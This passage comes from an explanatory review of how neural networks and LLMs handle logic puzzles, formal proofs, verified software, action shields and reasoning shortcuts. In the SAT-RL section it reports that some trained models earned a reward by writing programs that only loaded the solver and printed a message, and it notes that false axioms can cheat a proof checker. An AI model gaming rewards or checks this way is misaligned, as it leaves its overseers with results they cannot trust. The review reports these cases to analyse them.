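On 3-SAT problems with 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79 percent of the pairs right. With 50 variables, it got 35 percent right, and only about a fifth of its runs finished. Most models without special training in reasoning scored below 20 percent with 25 or more variables. GPT-5 was still accurate at 50 variables when each constraint had only two variables, a version that needs far less search. This suggests that GPT-5 struggled with the search in 3-SAT, not with reading the formulas.

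Zhang and colleagues also translated the same formulas into questions about whether a limited number of points in a graph can touch every line. The correct answers stayed the same, but GPT-5's score with 25 variables fell from 79 to about 27 percent.

If LLMs searched the way solvers do, the formulas that take a solver the most work should also be the hardest for LLMs. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested this with formulas about networks of points and links. Each link is on or off, and the formula specifies whether the number of "on" links at each point must be odd or even. Adding up the "on" links at every point counts each one twice, so the total is always even. If an odd number of points must have an odd count, the formula has no solution.

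Standard solvers cannot use this counting argument and have to search. If the network is shaped like a ladder, a solver can work its way along it and a short proof exists, but if the links are more tangled, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially. Although the two kinds of formula have almost the same number of constraints per variable, on formulas with about 60 variables a solver typically ran into 117 dead ends for the ladders and 5,550 for the tangled networks.

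The table shows how often three LLMs correctly judged that such formulas have no solution. The last row is for random formulas with many constraints, which were the easiest for the solver.

| Formula | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (easy for a solver) | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Tangled network (hard for a solver) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random, many constraints (easiest for a solver) | 27% | 0% | 2% |

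How hard a formula was for the solver did not predict how hard it was for the LLMs. However, Verma tested the LLMs only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and at 12 to 24 variables the tangled networks caused only about three and a half times as many dead ends as the ladders. Solver difficulty might predict LLM difficulty better on larger formulas, although the LLMs might then get almost everything wrong.

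Verma also tested formulas for the pigeonhole problem, as in the earlier example of 11 pigeons and 10 holes. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five to be unsatisfiable when they were in the standard layout. Verma then made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the order of the constraints, which does not change the logic or the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to an average of 7 percent. Llama 4 got none of the standard formulas right, so its accuracy could not fall.

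Llama 3.3 may have memorised that formulas in the standard layout have no solution. It wrongly rejected 19 percent of satisfiable formulas that resembled the pigeonhole problem, compared with 2 percent of similar-sized random ones. This supports the explanation, but the effect is too small to account for the whole drop. The renaming test used only five basic formulas and older models, and it scored only the verdict, which a model can guess.

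### Frontier LLMs on hard Sudoku puzzles

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, tested more recent LLMs on three kinds of puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard Sudokus. Snowflake Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 6 on a pattern of hexagons, and in Maze-Hard the task is to find a shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 puzzles of each kind. In October, three newer models did much better on 50 of each:

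| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard | Cost per Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% | $1.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% | $0.19 |

The April Snowflake puzzles came from an earlier generator, and some had extra cells filled in, which should have made them easier. The jump from 0 to 100 percent is therefore hard to interpret. The Sudokus and mazes came from the same collections both times. With only 50 puzzles, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

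Davis and colleagues do not say whether the models could use tools in the test. The prompts asked only for the finished grid. A model that could run code could presumably have written a short Sudoku solver, so the scores probably measure what these LLMs can do without one.

Many of the failures on Sudoku-Extreme were unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the 100,000-token limit on 14 of the 50 puzzles, and only three of its answers broke a Sudoku rule. A higher limit might have raised its score. On the mazes, the most common mistake was a path that reached the goal but was longer than necessary. The models also often wrote rows of 29 characters instead of 30, an error that has little to do with reasoning.

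### A network that narrows down the possibilities

The paper is mainly about a much smaller system, the Lattice Deduction Transformer. It has 800,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 Sudokus and their solutions for 13 minutes on one GPU. It solved 99.999 percent of the 422,786 test puzzles.

The system keeps a table of the digits that are still possible in each of the 81 cells, much as a person might pencil them in. A lattice is a mathematical structure that orders such tables by how much they rule out. Each round has three steps:

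1. The network estimates for each remaining digit whether it can still be part of a solution, and the system deletes digits with a probability below about 0.1.
2. The network also estimates whether the table has become contradictory. If so, or if a cell has no digits left, the system starts again from the original puzzle.
3. If some cells are still undecided, the system picks one of them at random, keeps only the digit that the network rates highest, and goes back to step 1.

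The system makes 64 such attempts in parallel and stops when one of them fills the grid. If none does within a set number of rounds, it gives no answer. It solved 99.988 percent of the puzzles with a limit of 1,000 rounds and 99.999 percent with a limit of 10,000.

Search was essential to this result, since only 11 percent of the puzzles were solved in the first step. The table matters too. Davis and colleagues trained an ordinary LLM with about 1,000 times as many weights to write out the solution directly, again from 1,000 puzzles, and it solved none of 256 test puzzles. However, the LLM had to answer without reasoning step by step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the table.

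An ordinary Sudoku solver deletes a digit only when the rules exclude it. For example, if a row already contains a 7, the solver deletes 7 from the other cells in that row. Such deletions are sound, meaning they never remove a digit that belongs to the solution. The Lattice Deduction Transformer learned from examples which deletions are safe, without being given the rules. Its training penalized deleting a correct digit eight times as heavily as keeping an incorrect one, which makes wrong deletions rare but does not rule them out.

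A version trained for half as long removed the correct digit in about 1.8 percent of its deletions, but still gave no wrong answers in 30,720 attempts. A wrong deletion makes the correct grid unreachable, and the network nearly always detected the contradiction and started again. The fully trained system gave 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts, each because it missed the contradiction.

These figures hold for puzzles like the ones in training, and they depend on how the training went:

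- Without extra training puzzles made by rotating the grids and swapping digits, 3.5 percent of the answers were wrong.
- With twice as much training, the number of wrong answers rose to 282.
- A version trained on Snowflake puzzles with up to 36 cells solved half of those with 60 cells and gave wrong answers to 31 percent.

In the last case, an exact rule would have worked as well on 60 cells as on 36. A simple program could also catch the wrong Sudoku answers. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a full grid that keeps the given digits and obeys the rules must be correct. This check would reject every wrong answer and leave those puzzles unsolved, but someone would have to write the rules for each new type of puzzle. Davis and colleagues instead designed a method that learns the rules from solved examples.

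*G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with an ordinary symbolic solver. The network proposes a complete solution to a Sudoku, and the solver tries the network's suggestions first. If a suggestion is wrong, the solver backtracks and tries other digits, so it is still guaranteed to find the correct solution.

The network alone solved 91.1 percent of the standard-sized Sudoku puzzles. Its suggestions typically made a simple backtracking program 33 times as fast, but they made Glucose, a modern solver, only 1.7 times as fast. CaDiCaL, another modern solver, did not become significantly faster, because it spent most of its time on preparation rather than search. A neural network therefore adds little to a good solver on Sudoku, but it should help more on problems where even good solvers spend most of their time searching.

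### Training an LLM to use a solver

An LLM with access to a solver can still fail if it uses the solver badly, as the small model on Chen's Raspberry Pi did. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained LLMs to translate puzzles more accurately, using a solver to check the translations.

They first showed the models 1,260 problems with correct solver programs. The models then practised on 1,575 puzzles from SAT-Bench, whose creators had an LLM turn random formulas into stories. The question is always whether all the conditions in the story can hold at once. The models could run programs and see the results before answering, and their rewards had four parts:

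| What the training rewarded | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the required format | 0.1 |
| The program runs and uses the solver named in the task | 0.1 |
| The answer is correct | 1 (0 for "I don't know", slightly below −1 for a wrong answer) |
| The program's formula is equivalent to the original one | 1 |

Guessing does not pay, because a random yes or no earns slightly less than nothing on average for correctness.

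The last reward, for equivalence, addresses mistranslation. Two formulas are equivalent if no assignment makes one true and the other false, which the Z3 solver can check. In the house puzzle, the reversed clue `blonde < Peter` would earn the reward for a correct answer, since the answer to "can all the conditions hold?" is still yes. It would not earn the reward for equivalence, because it allows different arrangements.

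However, if the original formula has no solution, any contradictory program passes the check, even "A and not A", because all formulas without a solution are equivalent to each other.

Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small LLM, improved from 14.1 to 97.2 percent on new SAT-Bench puzzles after it was trained to use tools, with an emphasis on solvers. The starting score is misleading because fewer than a fifth of the model's original answers were in a format the test could read. A better comparison is the same model trained to use tools without the emphasis on solvers, which scored 83.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger model without this training, scored 93.0 percent.

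Each part of the training contributed. Without the initial examples, accuracy was only 54.9 percent. Without the reward for equivalence, accuracy was 91.2 percent, but the share of programs with an equivalent formula fell from 94.0 to 80.6 percent, so at least a tenth of all the puzzles were answered correctly by a program that did not match them. Some programs only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for a program that runs.

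The training also helped with other puzzles. On Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of puzzle, the model's score rose from 33.9 to 59.9 percent, while the version trained without the emphasis on solvers reached 47.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5 percent, so the model's advantage over larger models did not extend to Enigmata.

Sun and Meel could reward translations equivalent to the original formula because SAT-Bench supplies that formula for every puzzle. When a user states a problem in ordinary language, there is no original formula. The trained model may translate the problem more accurately, but Z3 can't check the translation for equivalence.

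## Checking a neural network's output against formal rules

A finished Sudoku grid is quick to check, however long it took to find. So are mathematical proofs written in a formal language and some proofs about software. A neural network can therefore propose answers while a small, trustworthy program checks them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing formal proofs one of the best applications for LLMs. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, which wastes time but does not lead to a wrong result.

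### What a proof checker does

In Lean, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha]
  rw [hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement. Given whole numbers where `a` is twice `m` and `b` is twice `n`, the sum of `a` and `b` is twice `m + n`. The lines after `by` are the proof. The command `rw` replaces the left side of an equation with its right side, and `Nat.mul_add` is a theorem from Lean's library, which says that $k(m+n) = km + kn$. After each step, Lean works out what remains to prove:

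| Step | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| Start | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| `rw [ha]` | 2m + b = 2(m + n) |
| `rw [hb]` | 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | 2m + 2n = 2m + 2n, which Lean accepts as obvious |

If an LLM had proposed `Nat.add_comm`, the rule that $a + b = b + a$, as the last step, the goal would have become 2n + 2m = 2(m + n). Lean would have reported that this goal was still unproved, and the LLM could have used the message in its next attempt.

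The steps are only instructions for building a complete proof out of elementary logical moves. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that proof. A mistake in the code for `rw` might stop Lean from finding a proof, but it could not make the kernel accept a false theorem. Someone could still cheat by adding a false axiom, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation points out in a review of another project's Lean code. With the axiom 0 = 1, for example, they could prove anything. Lean has three standard axioms, and reviewers look at which axioms a proof uses.

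A network that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts would be useless to a mathematician who had to read every attempt. With an automated checker that takes one second per attempt, the network would find a proof in about 17 minutes on average.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses the checker during training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of machine-translated problems.

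AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game, where the position is whatever remains to prove and the moves are steps like `rw [ha]`. If each position allowed 20 sensible steps, there would be about $10^{13}$ sequences of ten steps, far too many to try. AlphaProof therefore uses a network to pick promising steps and a tree search to explore them, much as its predecessor AlphaZero did for chess and Go.

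Unlike a chess move, which leads to a single position, a proof step can leave several goals, all of which must be proved. A proof by induction, for instance, must show that a claim holds for 0 and that if it holds for $n$, it holds for $n+1$. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, AlphaProof scores such a step by its hardest goal. A step that leaves one trivial goal and one hopeless goal therefore gets a low score.

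Whenever the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, AlphaProof trains its network on that proof, which makes it better at harder problems. Nobody has to label or grade the proofs, and the network is never rewarded for a convincing but faulty argument. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof also trains during the attempt. It generates millions of variants of the problem and learns from those it can solve until it can solve the original. For example, if a problem concerns all whole numbers, a variant might concern only the even ones.

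Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, while the systems solved one problem in minutes and took up to three days for others. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand.

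### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof checker. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, reached a gold-medal score on the same problems with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean.

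So the checker was not necessary for solving olympiad problems, and in 2024 using it had required extra time and human translation. The prose systems did need people to read and grade their proofs, which is manageable for six problems with known solutions but much harder when an LLM produces hundreds of new results.

OpenAI used the proof checker Lean on some of the 722 AI-written papers it released in October 2026. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day over a sign error. The release included 290 Lean files, so most of the papers apparently relied on prose alone. About 38 of the files did not state the theorem that their paper claimed, so the check was valid but verified a different statement.

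### The large formal proofs of 2026

Two other results from 2026 show what formal proofs can add. One is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians already accepted. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, based on a simplified form of Wiles's proof. The Lean version has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

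The early attempts failed because the copies lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The copies succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a map of all the intermediate theorems and their dependencies. Formal language also let an agent build on another agent's theorem without rereading its proof, because Lean had already checked it. The final proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

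The other result was new. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could have checked that many pages, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code the next day.

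Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a week earlier. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Computers can answer the second and third. For the fourth, it helps to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug, and Novaknown counts six that accepted this proof. Only the first question needs a person, who has to read very little. Mathlib's statement is one formula:

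```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
  s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formula means that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number $s$, then $s$ has real part 1/2, unless $s$ is −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes $s = 1$, where the function has no value. A reader has to check the formula and the definitions it uses, such as `riemannZeta`, which other people had written and used before the proof existed.

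On the day of the certification, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written by hand for the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. LLMs can evidently help check prose proofs too, but experts still have to review the reported problems, and finding none would not show that a proof is correct.

Checking a proof does not show whether the result is new. According to Novaknown, of 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems (questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) that Terence Tao has tracked, 14 were already in earlier papers. Those 14 could still have passed every check in Lean.

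### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also verify programs, in which case the theorem is a statement about what a program does on every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs tried. Fuzzing, a common testing method, runs a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash, but there are more than $10^{240}$ different inputs of just 100 bytes.

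Proofs used to take too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof work on seL4, a small operating system kernel (the system's central program, unrelated to Lean's kernel), at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. For example, a test that tried many inputs to see whether the program crashed became a theorem that no input makes it crash. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

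According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these theorems cover only 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They apply to the compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

The comparison with seL4 therefore favours Claude. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the new proofs show only that programs do not crash or misuse memory. An image library could have such a proof and still decode every picture wrongly. The saving in labour is still real, and the weaker property matters a great deal for security because many attacks exploit memory errors.

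In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove stronger properties of a single program, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel accepted them. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines, but a reviewer who wants to know what they guarantee needs to read only the 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works.

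### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a program that checks each action a neural network proposes against a formal rule before the action reaches the controls. If the action would break the rule, the shield blocks it or substitutes a safe one. This suits systems such as self-driving cars, which have no time to wait for a proof about each steering action.

"Do not hit anything" is not enough as a rule for a single step, because a car can be in a position where a crash is already unavoidable. The shield has to keep the car out of such positions. A car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so the rule is that the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle ahead must always satisfy

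$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has an obstacle 20 metres ahead. If the network outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, after one second the car would be 10.5 metres from the obstacle, moving at 11 metres per second, and would need 12.1 metres to stop, so the shield blocks the action. If the network outputs an acceleration of zero, the car would be 12 metres away and would need 6.4 metres to stop, so the shield allows it.

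If the shield's information is correct, the car stops in time however bad the network's output is. Marra and colleagues add that a shield can also work during training, so that a robot learning by trial and error never makes the most dangerous errors. Here, one formula for stopping distance is enough to look several steps ahead, but looking ahead in complicated environments can require much more computation.

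The equivalent of a shield for text is usually called constrained decoding. An LLM writes one token at a time, each chosen from a list of tokens with probabilities. A program can set the probability of every token that would break the required format to 0 and scale up the others so they add up to 1 again. For instance, if a hospital's software accepts only a whole number of milligrams as a dose, the LLM cannot write "about twenty".

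This guarantees only the format, and it can make the content worse. Suppose the right dose is 2.5 milligrams. The LLM writes "2" and then assigns a probability of 0.97 to a decimal point, 0.02 to the end of the number and 0.01 to the digit "5". The format forbids the decimal point. After the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the end of the number has a probability of 0.67 and "5" has 0.33, so a third of the time the software receives a correctly formatted dose of 25 milligrams. Whoever chose the format made the mistake, because it could not express the correct dose.

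Some requirements apply to the whole output and are difficult to check one token at a time. Marra and colleagues give the example of protein design, where a biologist may need particular amounts of some amino acids and a certain overall electric charge. Neural networks often fail to satisfy several such conditions at once, which is a reason to combine a network with a solver.

A penalty during training, such as the semantic loss, only makes violations rarer. A trained network that makes ten decisions a second and proposes a forbidden action once in 100,000 decisions will do so roughly every three hours. With a shield, the network can propose the action just as often, but the car does not carry it out.

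### What the guarantee leaves out

All these guarantees are relative to a formal specification, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, an obvious specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The author also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. This omission is easy to spot, but similar ones are harder to find in a specification for a messaging app or a processor, which runs to thousands of lines.

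Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the 38 mismatched Lean files support their argument. Keles (2026), who is enthusiastic about the technology, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified.

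LLMs can write specifications too, but if the same LLM writes the program, the specification and the proof, all three may contain the same misreading of the task and still be consistent with each other. The Signal project kept people involved in writing specifications.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about what lies outside them. The Ethereum Foundation's review of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, lists several. Some are standard, such as that Lean's kernel is correct and that the official description of the processor was translated accurately. Others are specific to the project, such as that certain lookup tables are right and that memory behaves consistently. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the software could fail even though every proof is valid.

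A shield can also fail because it usually gets its facts from another neural network, which can be wrong. Suppose the car's camera system estimates that the obstacle is 20 metres away when it is really 12. The shield lets the car keep its speed of 8 metres per second, and after one second the car is 4 metres from the obstacle and needs 6.4 metres to stop. Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the largest error they expect from every measured distance, which makes the car brake earlier than it usually needs to. With a margin of 8 metres, the car would have stopped in time. The guarantee then holds as long as no error exceeds 8 metres, and the evidence for that comes from testing the camera system.

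## Interpretability, and right answers for the wrong reasons

When a neuro-symbolic system makes a mistake, a person can look at the symbols and rules that led to it, whereas a plain neural network has only millions of numerical weights to look at. This is one of the main reasons for building such systems. But the explanation is reliable only if the network has learned the right meanings for the symbols, and a network can give right answers for a long time after learning the wrong ones.

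### What a person can inspect and correct

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified self-driving task. A network takes a dashcam image and estimates the probability of a red light and the probability of a pedestrian. A fixed rule requires the car to stop if either is present. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that the car has to stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

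A person can inspect both estimates, the rule, and the way the rule combines them. If a passenger sees that the light is green and sets "red light" to 0, the probability of having to stop drops to 0.2. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this effect before making the correction. Marra and colleagues add that developers can train the network on such corrections, so it stops repeating the mistake.

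A system that used the rule only as a penalty during training is much less interpretable. Its network outputs both the symbols and the decision directly, so it could output "red light" and "go" together, and changing the symbol would not change the decision.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that it also matters when the symbols become visible. If an AI agent has to represent a refund amount as a symbol before paying it, a person or a program can check the amount first, whereas an explanation given after the payment comes too late. This is an argument for a design, not an experimental result, and Yang acknowledges that most existing systems of this kind use small networks and handle one narrow task.

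Even in the best case, the trace starts at the symbols, so it doesn't show whether the 0.9 for "red light" came from a traffic light or from the brake lights of the car in front.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that has to pass its information through a layer of concepts that people have named. One part, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input $x$, and a second part, $f$, predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

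$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The second part is usually a simple function, such as a weighted sum. Unlike the rule in the driving example, it is learned from data. The first part trains on examples in which people have labelled the concepts.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested such models on knee X-rays in 2020. Their model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and used them to grade the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The researchers then replaced some of the predicted concepts with values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the model's typical error (the root-mean-square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

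Someone has to choose the concepts and label them for many images. This removes one attraction of a system like DeepProbLog, which learned to read digits from their sums alone. Some newer models get the concept labels from a large pretrained model instead. Marra and colleagues warn that this can pass on the pretrained model's errors, and Marconato and colleagues cite findings that such models misidentify even some basic visual concepts.

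### Right answers from swapped symbols

Without concept labels, a system has only the final answers to learn from. Suppose it sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label states whether the digits differ. Now take a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | Network's reading | Correct label | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same | same |
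| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | different | different |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different | different |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same | same |

In a reasoning shortcut like this one, all the answers are right, so the loss is zero and gradient descent has nothing to correct. More data would not help, because the table already contains every possible pair.

The number of shortcuts depends on whether the network processes the two images separately or together. If it processes them separately, it can map the two digits in only four ways. Mapping both digits to 0, or both to 1, fails because every pair would then be labelled "same". That leaves the correct mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1, so there is one shortcut. A network that processes both images together can output either "0, 0" or "1, 1" for each of the two "same" pairs, and either "0, 1" or "1, 0" for each of the two "different" pairs. That makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to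 get every label right, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

If $M$ combinations of symbols share a label, a network that reads all the symbols in a combination at once can map each combination to any of the $M$ without changing the answer, so there are $M^M$ possible mappings. In digit addition, ten ordered pairs add up to 9, which gives $10^{10}$ mappings for that total alone.

Marra and colleagues describe an even weaker form of training. The system is given three images of digits and only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network that classifies every image as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

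We can work out all the solutions here. Suppose the network reads every image of the digit $d$ as $f(d)$, and the training data include every valid sum. Then 0 + 0 = 0 gives $f(0) = 0$, 1 + 1 = 2 gives $f(2) = 2f(1)$, and continuing in this way gives $f(9) = 9f(1)$. Since $f(9)$ has to be a single digit, $f(1)$ can only be 0 or 1. The network therefore reads either every digit correctly or every digit as 0, and a single labelled image of a 1 would distinguish the two cases.

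Rules of the form "if P then Q" have a similar weakness. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy such a rule by never predicting P. For example, a network that never detects ambulances always satisfies the rule "if there is an ambulance behind you, pull over".

Shortcuts can be dangerous when developers reuse the symbols for another task. In the driving task, a network could output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and the car would still stop exactly when it should. Suppose the developers then put the same network in an emergency vehicle, with a new rule that it may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the vehicle drives on.

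The original car already used the shortcut, so whenever it stopped for a pedestrian, its trace falsely gave a red light as the reason. A formal proof that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true would have been valid, but it would not have shown that the car stops for actual pedestrians, because the car classified them as red lights.

Marconato and colleagues stress that shortcuts do no harm if people only want correct answers to the original task. Shortcuts also do not break the rule, because the symbolic part still enforces it. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that DeepProbLog is prone to shortcuts, as are systems that train with a logical penalty or with softened logic. Shortcuts arise because several readings fit the same answer, and changing the inference method does not alter that.

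### When the rule pins down the symbols

A network that reads each digit image separately and gets the total right for every pair must be reading the digits correctly, because each digit gives a different total when added to itself. This argument fails if the task is to say whether the two digits differ, because the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 then have the same label.

Marconato and colleagues review a proof that extends the argument to every rule that tells such pairs apart, including when the answers are only nearly perfect. For pairs, the proof guarantees only that the share of misread symbols shrinks in proportion to the square root of the share of wrong answers. Ignoring constants, a system that gets 1 percent of its answers wrong could misread 10 percent of its symbols.

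The training data also have to contain the right examples. Suppose the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5, which then determines 3 and 4, and 3 determines 2.

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss writes the conditions for a shortcut as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines instead whether any shortcut exists, and proves that certifying a set of rules as free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means that a shortcut is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always show quickly that there are none.

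The paper also analysed eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for studying shortcuts. It considered only networks that never give two different concepts the same symbol, which excludes solutions like reading everything as 0 but still allows swapping 0 and 1. With this restriction, two of the tasks had no shortcuts, but SDD-OIA, a driving task, still had at least 10,000.

Such counts need some care because many shortcuts are variants of each other. Researchers have proposed grouping them by the symmetries of a rule. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) found that one published definition based on these symmetries fails on benchmarks whose attributes have different numbers of possible values, such as fewer colours than shapes. Applying the definition requires first converting the benchmark into a uniform format, and different conversions lead to different verdicts.

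### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. But if the network can read all the concepts at once, ruling out every shortcut may require labelled examples of every combination, and twenty yes/no concepts have more than a million combinations. Reading each object separately greatly reduces the labelling needed, but objects are harder to separate in a busy street scene than when each digit has its own image.

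A version that needs less labelling uses only a few labelled images as anchors. The network has to place images of the same concept close together in its internal space, and it names a new image after the nearest anchor. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tested this with one labelled example per concept, using the F1 score, which combines how many of the reported concepts are right with how many of the true ones the network finds. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4 to 96 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition that allows many shortcuts, and from 25 to 94 percent on Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of coloured shapes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled image per digit to choose between interpretations that the final label leaves open.

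These are large gains for very few labels, but they depend on the network representing images of the same concept similarly, as it does with handwritten digits and simple shapes. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports improvements on BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images, but according to Marconato and colleagues, neither anchors nor full concept labels have prevented all shortcuts there.

Training on several tasks at once can also narrow the options. In the example with only two sums, suppose the system must also determine whether the first digit is larger than the second. The earlier shortcut now fails, because it reads 3 + 2 as 1 + 4, and 1 is not larger than 4. But reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 satisfies both tasks. Asking for the product of the digits instead works better, since two numbers with the sum 9 and the product 20 must be 4 and 5. A network could still swap the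 4 and the 5, which Marconato and colleagues overlook when they write that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading. With all three tasks, only the correct reading remains, but developers then need three labels for every example, and it is often unclear which extra tasks would help.

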